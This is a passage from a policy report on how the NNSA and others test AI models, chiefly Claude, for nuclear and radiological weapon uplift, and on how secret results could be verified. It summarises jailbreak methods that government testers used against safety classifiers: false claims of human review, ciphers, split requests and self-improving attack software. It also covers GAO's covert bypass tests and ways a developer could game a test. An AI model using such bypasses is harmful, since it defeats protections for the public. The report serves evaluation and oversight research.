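Only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift, and the clearest gain was in the technical quality of plans written from scratch. Amazon then trained the model to address the weaknesses it had found, updated its content moderation system, and repeated the test. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but give no scores for the second test.

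The radiological result matters most for companies that don't run such tests. Amazon found a problem without using secret knowledge and considered it serious enough to fix before wider release. Claude is a different model and may behave differently, but Anthropic had no internal test that could have shown whether it does.

### How much the nuclear result shows

The absence of nuclear uplift is weaker evidence than it looks. The technical experts gave the assisted nuclear plans an average chance of delivery of only 8% or 9%, depending on whether participants wrote or revised the plan with the model. An improvement had to be at least ten percentage points to count as material, which was impossible on this measure because the plans made without the model could not have scored below zero. Even an increase from 2% to 8% would not have counted.

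Uplift could still have appeared on other measures, such as the accuracy and completeness of each step. But a fixed margin of ten points is a poor way to detect help with very unlikely crimes. A future trial could also set a limit on how many times more likely success becomes.

The historical benchmark of 17% is also uncertain. It comes from 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material, and authorities recovered the material in all but four. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 37%. The data leave out undetected thefts, which would raise the figure, and attempts that failed before anyone got the material, which would lower it.

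Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that nobody carried out any of the plans. The graders could only estimate what would happen, and for radiological attacks their estimates of success were much higher than the historical record supports. This gap means the 23% is not a forecast, but it does not undermine the comparison between people with and without the model, because the same experts graded both groups' plans without knowing which was which.

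The trial's greatest strength is that Amazon could repeat it, though that would take a lot of expert work. The group sizes imply about 700 plans, and at least four experts graded each one, so the first round alone took some 2,800 gradings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do a first round of grading for human experts to check. That would help most with frequent model updates, when a developer mainly wants to know whether anything has changed.

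### Testing weapon design from open sources

For weapon design, a developer could write questions on published physics and engineering. Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule out a dangerous ability from tests that can establish it. Questions on published material can rule out a dangerous ability in weaker models, because a model that fails basic reactor physics is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. If a stronger model passes, it may or may not be dangerous, and the developer then needs a harder test.

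In biology, Opus 4.6 scored too well on Anthropic's automated tests for them to rule out that it had reached the higher threshold. The model's system card called these tests "largely saturated", and Anthropic turned instead to expert red teaming and trials with human participants. Similar work on nuclear weapon design would require people with clearances. Unclassified questions would therefore reveal least about the strongest models, which most need testing.

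Tests that need no secret knowledge could still help a developer decide when to ask the NNSA for a fresh assessment, such as when a new version does much better than the last on long calculations or on finding errors in an engineering design. The tasks would have to be long, because short ones can rank models wrongly. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 roughly matched a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, on automated biology tests. It then gave both models 24 hours to design 30 proteins that bind to a particular target. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none after the model got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are thin evidence, but a weapon project is more like the long design task than a short test.

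The government could make open testing easier without sharing secrets. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, collected the views of 15 national laboratory experts for the NNSA office that works on nuclear security abroad. The experts wanted the office to develop test methods and realistic scenarios that others could use in their own evaluations, rather than certify products. The paper also proposes a shared testbed for AI systems used in nuclear security.

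These proposals concern AI that protects nuclear sites, for example by analysing camera footage or detecting disloyal staff, not what a chatbot might tell a thief. But both kinds of testing could use similar scenarios. Someone who knows how real attacks unfold could describe a convincing fictional site with fictional weaknesses, and a developer could test whether a model finds them. Baweja and colleagues also want the testbed to examine how adversaries might use the systems, but the possible users they name are foreign partners, reactor companies and regulators, not AI developers.

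### What dependence costs

A developer still needs the NNSA to test for weapon design, and one drawback is delay. Anthropic lists 15 models from the Claude 3 generation of early 2024 to February 2026, or about one every seven weeks. The 30-day evaluation in Biden's memorandum would have taken more than half of that interval, not counting the time to install the model. If the five developers with government testing agreements all released models at this rate, the agency would have to finish a test every nine or ten days. It could reasonably skip minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates were minor.

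In biology, Anthropic can check for itself whether a result from one version of a model applies to another. It tests several versions during training and has found that some do better on CBRN tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so it reports the highest score from any version. For Opus 4.6, it ran the slow trials with human participants on an earlier version, then compared both versions on automated tests to check that the earlier one was about as capable as the released model. Anthropic has not described a similar check for nuclear risk. Without one, applying an NNSA finding to a later model means assuming that nothing important has changed.

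Coarse feedback makes problems harder to fix. Amazon knew which stages of an attack its model helped with, so it could train the model not to help with them. A developer that learns only that its model is worrying might have to make it refuse a much wider range of questions, including legitimate ones from physics students and reactor engineers. The NNSA's risk indicators reduce this problem for Anthropic by identifying sensitive topics, but they don't show which of Claude's answers were good enough to be dangerous.

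Over time, a developer that runs no tests may also fail to build the expertise to interpret other people's. Anthropic's experience hints at this even in biology, where it runs many tests with outside partners. It found it difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed the higher threshold, partly because "information access restrictions" limited its understanding of state bioweapons programmes. It presumably knows even less about state nuclear programmes.

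### Cleared staff, a cleared site or a faster service

Hiring a few people with Q clearances would solve some of these problems. They could discuss a result with the NNSA's experts and judge how worried the developer should be. OpenAI already has cleared researchers. But cleared employees could not explain the classified reasons for their advice to uncleared managers, who would have to accept or reject that advice without being able to question it. The rules on who can hold a clearance, and for what work, would also restrict the developer's choice of staff.

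A cleared site would be a much larger commitment. Its main advantage would be quick access to a model in a secure place, but that access is now easier to get. Anthropic says it already offers Claude to cleared government users on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret networks and exempts them from its real-time filters for chemical and biological weapons. That access does not by itself permit work with Restricted Data, but the NNSA's new cloud environment does. The developer would still lack the questions and reference answers, which would belong to the government. The government could withhold them even from a cleared site.

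A faster service from the NNSA would probably be better value. The agency could keep an automated test inside its own facility, run it on each new version a developer submitted, and return one of three grades. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in biology. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics holds unpublished measurements of modified virus shells. Claude predicts which shells will assemble correctly and submits its predictions once, and Anthropic reports the score. Anthropic can therefore compare one model with the next while the test data stay unpublished.

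Such a service should leak very little. A choice between three grades carries at most 1.6 bits of information, so even 50 tests would reveal less than 80 bits, about as much as ten characters of text. The danger is that a developer could submit many slightly different versions of its model to find out how the test works, or train the model to get a good grade. The NNSA could discourage both by limiting the number of submissions and changing the questions. It would also have to keep people involved, because an automated test can miss the abilities that matter in a long project.

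Developers could use the service without cleared staff, although having one or two would make the grades more useful. A cleared site makes sense mainly for a company that already does a lot of classified work. Radiological tests and trials on the theft of material require neither cleared staff nor a cleared site, and a developer could start them without waiting for the NNSA.

### Whose capacity is it?

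A developer can rely on outsiders for a test and still be able to run it. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop the virology tasks that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic runs the tasks itself and has reused them across models with only technical adjustments. If a partner left, Anthropic could keep using them, at least until they became too easy for its models. Amazon relied on outside experts for its trial, but it decided when to run the trial, saw the detailed results and was able to repeat the trial after changing the model.

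The NNSA's red teaming of Claude does not meet this standard. Anthropic cannot repeat the tests alone or examine the answers, and it would have no substitute if the agency withdrew. The classifier comes closer to meeting it, since Anthropic can run the classifier without the agency, at least until the indicators need updating.

Depending on the government for testing has one advantage, which is that the developer does not judge its own model. Amazon's claim to have fixed its radiological problem rests on a test that Amazon designed with its contractor, of a model it wanted to release. An NNSA verdict would be more credible, if somebody could see it. Anthropic accurately describes its NNSA partnership as "third-party testing", but the arrangement leaves the company without a nuclear test of its own.

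## Who can check a result that cannot be published

When a developer says that the government tested its model for nuclear risk, it is making several claims. A test took place on a particular version of the model, with the safeguards on or off. The testers used some method and reached some result, and the developer may have changed the model afterwards. Secrecy rules apply mainly to the details of the method and the result. Outsiders could in principle check the rest, but for Claude they can confirm very little.

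The table below shows who could confirm each claim about the NNSA's tests of Claude. "On request" means a body could probably get the information through its official powers but is not publicly known to have done so. "If told" means the NNSA or Anthropic would have to volunteer the information. "From records" means Anthropic could prove the claim by showing its files.

| Claim | Developer | NNSA | CAISI | Committees of Congress | GAO or DOE inspector general | Independent evaluator | Public |
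|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test took place | Yes | Yes | If told | On request | On request | From records | For the 2024–25 pilot |
| Which version | Yes | Yes | If told | On request | On request | From records | Two models only |
| Safeguards on or off | Yes | Yes | If told | On request | On request | From records | No |
| Method | In outline | Yes | If told | On request | On request | With clearance | In outline |
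| Result | Summary only | Yes | If told | On request | On request | With clearance | No |
| Change afterwards | Yes | By retesting | By retesting, except on weapon design | On request | On request | By retesting, except on weapon design | The classifier only |

Only the NNSA, which ran the test, can confirm the method and the result in full without asking anyone else. The public knows more about the pilot than about later tests of particular models, because both an NNSA official and Anthropic spoke about the pilot. For the later tests, the public has to rely almost entirely on Anthropic's statements.

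CAISI would be an obvious second source, but it concentrates on other risks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide presentation from March, lists cyber, chemical and biological capabilities as the subjects of CAISI's national security evaluations. Members of Congress can see classified material without a clearance because of their office, although their aides need one. A committee could ask to see the NNSA's results and announce whether it was satisfied. But few members could judge an answer about weapon physics, so they would depend on the NNSA to explain it.

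### Reviews that have taken place

There is no known published review of the NNSA's model testing. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists the audits and inspections that the office issued between October 2025 and March 2026. Some are about the NNSA, including its subcontracts and an energy-saving contract at the Pantex weapons plant, but no title mentions AI model testing. The office also closes some reviews without disclosing them, so it may have reviewed the testing in secret.

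The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) treats AI as one of the department's main management problems, but it discusses how the department uses AI and organises its data, not how it tests other people's models. The closest precedent is the office's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), which audited AI in the department's intelligence work against requirements that Congress had set in an intelligence law. Auditors can therefore examine AI programmes in a largely classified field if they have a standard to audit against. For nuclear model testing, the deadlines and annual reports in Biden's memorandum could have served as that standard, but the memorandum no longer applies.

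Congress can also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on its behalf, to review model testing. In a classified annex to its report on the 2020 defence bill, a Senate committee told GAO to review how the NNSA protects nuclear weapons from cyberattack. GAO published its assessment in 2022, with nine recommendations. In July 2026, GAO reviewed the NNSA's planning for its scientific facilities. A committee could order a review of model testing in the same way, without waiting for the ATOMIC Act to pass.

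GAO has meanwhile run its own covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and released a report on them on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators tried to plan a bombing with two of the platforms and an attack on the electrical grid with the other two. They got past each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the tests and that outside experts confirmed the plans would have worked.

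GAO published its finding that all four platforms failed, but withheld the prompts, the methods for getting past the safeguards and the details of the plans. It also did not reveal which platform produced which plan, which protects the companies more than the public because readers already know that all four failed. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the platforms. The tests did not cover nuclear weapons, but they show that a government body can announce a bad result about a product on sale. They are a weaker precedent for weapon design, because the experts' confirmation of a result would also be secret.

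### What Anthropic has disclosed about other government tests

Anthropic has described other government tests of its systems in far more detail. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers work with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute on "constitutional classifiers", which detect attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic gave the two bodies versions of Claude ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, and showed them the design of the safeguards, the policy on forbidden content and the classifiers' live scores.

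The government testers found they could bypass an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the conversation. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers, split them into innocent-looking pieces, and built software that improved its own attacks. One attack worked across many harmful requests, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response because a simple patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, gives a similar account of the company's work with both bodies.

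Of the claims in the table, Anthropic's account covers the safeguards, the method, the main findings and the changes, but omits the number of attempts, the success rate and the exact dates. It is also vague about which versions were tested. Anthropic writes that both bodies tested the classifiers "on models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 prior to deployment", yet the system card for Opus 4.1 reported no new pre-deployment evaluations from outside government partners. Both statements can be true if the card refers to tests of the model's capabilities and the later account refers to tests of its safeguards, but readers have to guess whether that is the case.

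Part of the difference from the NNSA's work is legitimate, because Anthropic could fix a weakness in a classifier and then describe it safely, whereas a description of what Claude knows about weapon design would remain dangerous. But secrecy about weapons does not explain why Anthropic told readers which protections CAISI's testers had switched off but gave no such information about the NNSA's testers.

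### Regulators and auditors without access

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply, and it requires every signatory to assess the risk from CBRN weapons. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They may redact the report only where national security laws that apply to them require it, so a developer bound by such a law could black out the nuclear result and still follow the code.

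The AI Office could ask for other evidence. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which the office is part of, has been able to enforce the rules on these models, including by demanding documents and evaluating a model itself. But it has no authority over the NNSA, and Anthropic cannot hand over questions and answers it never received. Even the metrics might need American permission to leave the country, because the United States can restrict the export of unclassified information.

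European plant operators could help the office examine radiological risk and the security of nuclear sites. For weapon design, the office could turn to France, the EU's only nuclear-armed member. French weapons scientists could grade a model's answers from their own knowledge, but French secrecy law would keep the details from the office. The office would still be relying on a result it could not inspect, though it would have two governments' opinions.

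California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers models that give expert-level help with CBRN weapons, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact material to protect national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as possible, describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it.

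That last duty is of limited help, since Anthropic can keep only what the NNSA gave it. A more useful provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the state's attorney general obtained the NNSA's metrics from Anthropic, the office could check the company's public claims against them, but not whether the metrics themselves were right.

Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. An auditor without a clearance could read Anthropic's correspondence with the NNSA, confirm when the company sent each model, and check that a promised safeguard exists. An auditor who could not examine the nuclear result should say so in the audit, as financial auditors do when a client cannot show them part of the accounts. An audit that certified only that nuclear testing took place could give readers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

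Anthropic's own arrangements have the same gap. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows outside reviewers to receive a nearly complete version of the company's risk reports and comment publicly, including on whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic must commission such a review if a report covers models above a very high capability level and omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic can withhold anything it cannot legally share, and reviewers cannot disclose national security information. The policy also has no specific nuclear threshold, so the NNSA's findings might never appear in the report reviewers receive.

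### What Britain may see

Britain has better access to American nuclear secrets than any other country. In 1958 Congress changed the Atomic Energy Act to let the United States share weapons information with an ally that had made substantial progress on its own weapons. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July, and in 2024 they amended it so that it no longer needs periodic renewal. It lets them exchange classified information to plan defences, train personnel, judge what potential enemies could do with atomic weapons and, under stricter conditions, improve their own weapon designs.

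A test of whether a model could help a hostile state or group build a bomb plausibly counts as judging the abilities of potential enemies. If so, the NNSA could show its results to experts at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains British warheads, or ask them to mark the model's answers again. But the agreement permits but does not require exchanges, and each government decides whether sharing a particular item is worth the risk. Britain also may not pass American information to third countries or unauthorised people.

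The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science ministry, does not get this access automatically. Its published tests for weapons risks cover chemistry and biology, and it is not publicly known to have tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapon design. It could do so with help from the Atomic Weapons Establishment. But British and American weapons scientists have exchanged information for decades, so Britain might need American consent to publish even a separate finding of its own.

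The institute would still be useful because it publishes more than its American counterparts tend to. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the transatlantic think tank CEPA, notes that the institute released a warning about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model within a week. CEPA also observes that other governments do not want to rely on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. If Britain stated that its own experts had looked at the NNSA's evidence, those governments would have a second source, though not a fully independent one.

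### The call for evidence and the case for secrecy

The argument over secret testing has so far been more about cyberattacks than nuclear weapons, because of the June 2026 order on early access. In October, Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists warned against accepting AI assessments on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". She mainly objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. No one outside the process has the expertise needed to catch a mistake.

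Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit bodies that work mainly for a government sponsor, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive early access. She accepts that another assessor would add time and cost.

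The proposal only partly fits nuclear testing, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are themselves federally funded research centres sponsored by the NNSA. Adding one of them as an assessor would bring in new experts, but the NNSA would still be their sponsor. A centre with another sponsor would be more independent, though it would need people with Q clearances and some experience of weapon design, most of whom work or have worked for the three laboratories.

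Two other proposals, both from the Federation of American Scientists, would build new institutions. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends a much larger CAISI with high-security computing facilities, and *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends a research centre for the Commerce Department, free of commercial interests. Either could become a second site for classified tests. Recruiting people who could grade weapon design would take years, and there are few of them.

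Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August to ask how it decides that a model is a security risk, whether independent experts take part, and how a developer can appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The NNSA could report on its tests of AI models for nuclear risk in the same format.

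The case against disclosing even modest facts is serious. Test dates, for example, could show that the agency rushed to retest a model after a particular upgrade. A detailed account of the method would help a developer train its model to pass and show a foreign intelligence service what American experts look for. Each new reviewer also adds to the risk of a leak.

Critics reply that secrecy also does harm. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts classified AI review with drug approval and vehicle safety, where courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually examine the records. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details of the government's cyber tests must stay classified, but warns that secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism whichever way a decision goes. This warning applies strongly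 to a finding that a model poses little nuclear risk, because the finding will do little to reassure people who suspect the agency or the company.

The agency could address most of the worry about hurried retests by publishing dates and versions some months late. For cyber tests, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but having a public rule for which models the government reviews. A public rule for nuclear tests would let outsiders notice when a model that should have been tested was not.

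### Ways to check a secret result

The government already publishes facts about sensitive reviews without revealing their contents. In its half-yearly report, the DOE Office of Inspector General counts the notices it has issued about computer security weaknesses and the recommendations that remain open, but withholds the details as too sensitive. Six of the 30 latest notices went to the NNSA, which had 22 open recommendations. The NNSA could publish a similar count of its model tests, listing the model, dates, general method and number of experts for each.

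A developer could tie a test to an exact version of a model by computing a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters. Changing a single parameter changes the hash completely, and the hash reveals nothing useful about the model. The NNSA would record the hash of the copy it tested, and an auditor at the company could compare it with the hash of the model on sale. Nobody would need a clearance to confirm which version the NNSA tested.

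Checking the marks requires a second cleared team, which could mark the answers without seeing the first team's marks. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's weapons work, so the practice would be familiar. If each team overlooks a dangerous answer 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will overlook the same answer 4% of the time. But the teams have similar training and may miss the same things. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will overlook the same answer 12% of the time, which is a good reason to use British experts or retired designers as well.

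The second team could mark only a random sample of the answers. If the first team had marked 10% of the answers wrongly, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those errors about 96% of the time. The NNSA could then publish how often the teams disagreed. This is much safer than publishing the score, because two teams can agree closely whether the model is harmless or dangerous. The agreement rate would mean little if almost every answer was plainly useless, since even careless markers would agree. The organisers could guard against this by mixing in answers of known quality written by a cleared expert.

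Sealed predictions guard against testers deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the results. Before a test, the NNSA would write down the score at which it would call the model a serious concern, add a long random number, and publish a hash of the whole text. Without the random number, anyone could hash each of the few plausible scores and find the match. A cleared reviewer could later check the original text against the hash and confirm that the threshold had not changed.

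A developer could also seal predictions, based on its own open tests, of whether the NNSA will grade a model low, medium or high. If the comparison with the actual grades were left to cleared reviewers, the developer could learn how often it was right without the grades becoming public. Random guessing would get five grades in a row right only about once in 243 attempts, so five correct predictions would suggest that the open tests agree with the secret ones. But if the NNSA graded every model low, a developer could be right five times by always predicting "low".

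Outside reviewers with security clearances could check a result that cannot be published. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government, has long studied classified questions about nuclear weapons. Such a group could read the test questions, check a sample of the marks and publish a short statement on whether the method supports the conclusion. The government would still control the reviewers' clearances and check their statement for secrets before release. It would help if the reviewers could disclose that officials had removed something, even if they could not say what it was.

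Technical methods could handle some of the checking. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly, and the NNSA has more to protect than most evaluators. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to run the model on the test questions inside a sealed part of a computer chip. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the parameters of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the British institute used only public material.

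The NNSA can already hide its questions by bringing a model into its own facility, so this method would add little secrecy. The pilot also ran on Google's own cloud, which is unsuitable for Restricted Data. For testing models for nuclear risk, the method is more useful as a way to produce a hardware-signed record of which model and test program ran together. A similar record from an NNSA facility could prove that an automated test was run on a particular version of a model, but not that the questions were good or the grading program was correct.

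### How arms-control inspectors check a warhead

Arms-control experts have worked for decades on ways to confirm facts about an object without revealing its design to inspectors. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, inspectors counted warheads beneath covers. They could also use a neutron detector to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as declared. No treaty has required inspectors to confirm that a warhead is genuine, but researchers have developed several ways to do so.

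One method uses an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, and a simple computer checks the reading against agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red light. The host has to be sure the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure the host has not rigged it to show green. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway built such a device together, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to receive weapon design information.

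Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in 2014 that never records the secret at all. The inspector wants to know whether an object matches a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host secretly preloads each detector with the reverse of the reading that the reference would produce. If *r* is the reference reading at some point, *x* is the reading from the object and *N* is an agreed total, the detector starts at *N* − *r* and ends at:

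*N* − *r* + *x*

For a matching object *x* equals *r*, so every detector ends at *N* and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If *N* is 10,000 and *r* is 3,000, the host preloads 7,000. A fake that lets 4,000 neutrons through would bring the count to 11,000, revealing the mismatch. The host could try to hide the fake by preloading 6,000, but the inspector decides at random which detectors go with the reference and which with the object, so the host would have to guess where to use the lower preload. It would guess wrong half the time and get through ten rounds undetected only about once in 1,000 attempts. In practice the readings vary a little by chance, and the inspector has to allow for that.

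Some of these methods also apply to AI models. A fingerprint of the parameters can confirm that two copies of a model match, and a three-grade verdict works much like the coloured light. Random sampling makes it risky for the NNSA to grade answers carelessly. Joint inspection of the grading software would resemble the British and Norwegian work on a shared device.

The hardest part of warhead inspection, establishing a standard for comparison, does not carry over to AI models. Inspectors compare a warhead with a trusted reference or with a physical property that both sides have agreed to measure. AI testing has no reference model that everyone accepts as safe, and experts must judge whether an answer would help a weapon builder. A sealed device could apply that judgement faithfully even if the judgement were wrong. Agreement between the two sides in arms control is good evidence because they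 are rivals, but a developer and its government tester may both prefer a favourable result, so their agreement may be weaker evidence. A sealed warhead also stays unchanged, whereas a developer can retrain a model the day after its test, so someone would have to check the fingerprint again at every release.

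## What depends on good relations between a developer and the government

The NNSA tests Claude under a voluntary agreement, and no other American agency knows enough about weapon design to take over that part of the testing. In 2026 President Trump tried to remove Anthropic's products from the whole federal government because of a dispute over military uses of Claude. The dispute was unrelated to the nuclear tests but could have ended them, and whether they stopped is not publicly known. Even when relations are good, the NNSA has a stake in the companies whose models it judges, because it wants commercial AI for its own work on nuclear weapons.

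### The conflict over military use

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In the lawsuit that followed, Anthropic claimed that the Pentagon had agreed to those limits.

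Part of the dispute concerned a hypothetical nuclear attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a defence official's account of a meeting at which the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

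On 27 February 2026, about an hour before a Pentagon deadline, Trump announced on social media that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Fortune (2026) reports that he allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, said it was removing Anthropic from its main list of approved suppliers.

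Hegseth used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government-wide ban and one of the two designations on 26 March. She delayed her order by a week so that the government could appeal, and it did (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*, 2026). On 27 August she made her decision permanent. According to MeriTalk, she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond.

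On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because the surrounding words in the law refer to sabotage and malice. Lin thought officials had acted because of Anthropic's criticism, while the majority in Washington thought they had acted because of the contract dispute.

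On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

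A separate conflict began on June 12, when the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP reports that Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers, but said the security issue the government had raised did not justify such steps. Anthropic continued to launch models after the order, publishing a system card for Claude Opus 5 in July.

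### What is known about the NNSA and the laboratories

A week after Trump's announcement, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The department evidently went further, as MeriTalk lists it among eight agencies that had issued final orders to end their use of Anthropic products. Anthropic's challenge to all of those orders succeeded in the August ruling.

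Press accounts do not establish whether the department's order covered the tests. Red-teaming Claude requires running it, so a literal reading of Trump's words would have stopped the NNSA's work. A narrower reading would have allowed it, because an agency can test a product for dangers without relying on it. Officials have not said publicly which reading they followed.

If the ban stopped the tests, it may not have stopped them for long. Lin's first order took effect in early April, about five weeks after Trump's announcement. Anthropic had been releasing a model about every seven weeks, so the gap would probably have affected one release at most. But Lin only removed the ban and did not require anyone to resume work with the company. According to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, she wrote that the government could still take any lawful action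 it could have taken before. The NNSA could therefore let a voluntary testing agreement lapse for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of staff, and Anthropic would have little ground to object.

The laboratories' own use of Claude is also unclear. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that when the ban came, Claude was available throughout the Livermore weapons laboratory and at Lawrence Berkeley, which does civilian science. On 6 April, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reported that federal workers were regaining access to Claude for Government. But Livermore had a different product, Claude for Enterprise, and most of its staff work for the contractor that runs the laboratory rather than the federal government. The report is therefore weak evidence that Livermore's scientists had lost access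 to Claude or that they regained it.

Read literally, Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors covered Amazon, which sells services to the military and hosts Claude on classified government networks. If Amazon had complied, the NNSA might have lost access to the computers it appears to have used for its first tests. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a boycott.

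The September ruling in Washington is narrower and leaves civilian agencies free to use Claude, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, so the ruling does not bind it directly. But contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the National Law Review expects some to drop Anthropic's products entirely because they cannot easily separate that work from the rest. The weapons laboratories also do projects for the Pentagon, so they could drop the products too.

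The June directive has no known connection to nuclear testing. A copy of a model on a closed government network might have kept working after Anthropic switched off its commercial service, but no one has reported that the NNSA had a copy of Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

CAISI was apparently less exposed. Lin found no final order to end the use of Claude at the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, and in May CAISI still counted Anthropic among the companies with testing agreements. The Department of Energy's relations with Anthropic also seem to have improved by the autumn. On 8 October Anthropic promised $150 million over three years to support the department's Genesis Mission by giving federal researchers access to Claude, according to *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI* in CoinGape, which mainly covers cryptocurrency.

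### The agency's own demand for AI

The NNSA's leaders want to use AI to speed up their work on American nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Brandon Williams, the agency's head, describes a plan under the Genesis Mission for the weapons laboratories to use AI and classified data to improve warhead designs, find new materials and shorten production. He distinguishes this from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which he says belong to the president alone.

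In June the agency announced an early result, a test vehicle called Aires Tide that its scientists developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing (NNSA, 2026). The vehicle measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Williams is mainly interested in the method, which he thinks can produce future systems at a fraction of the usual time and cost.

In December 2025, a week after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the NNSA asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks for ideas. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025) reports that the agency wanted to know about building and improving AI, running it in classified environments, preparing training data and forming partnerships. Answers were due by 23 January 2026. The request does not commit the agency to buying anything, but it shows what the agency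 is looking for.

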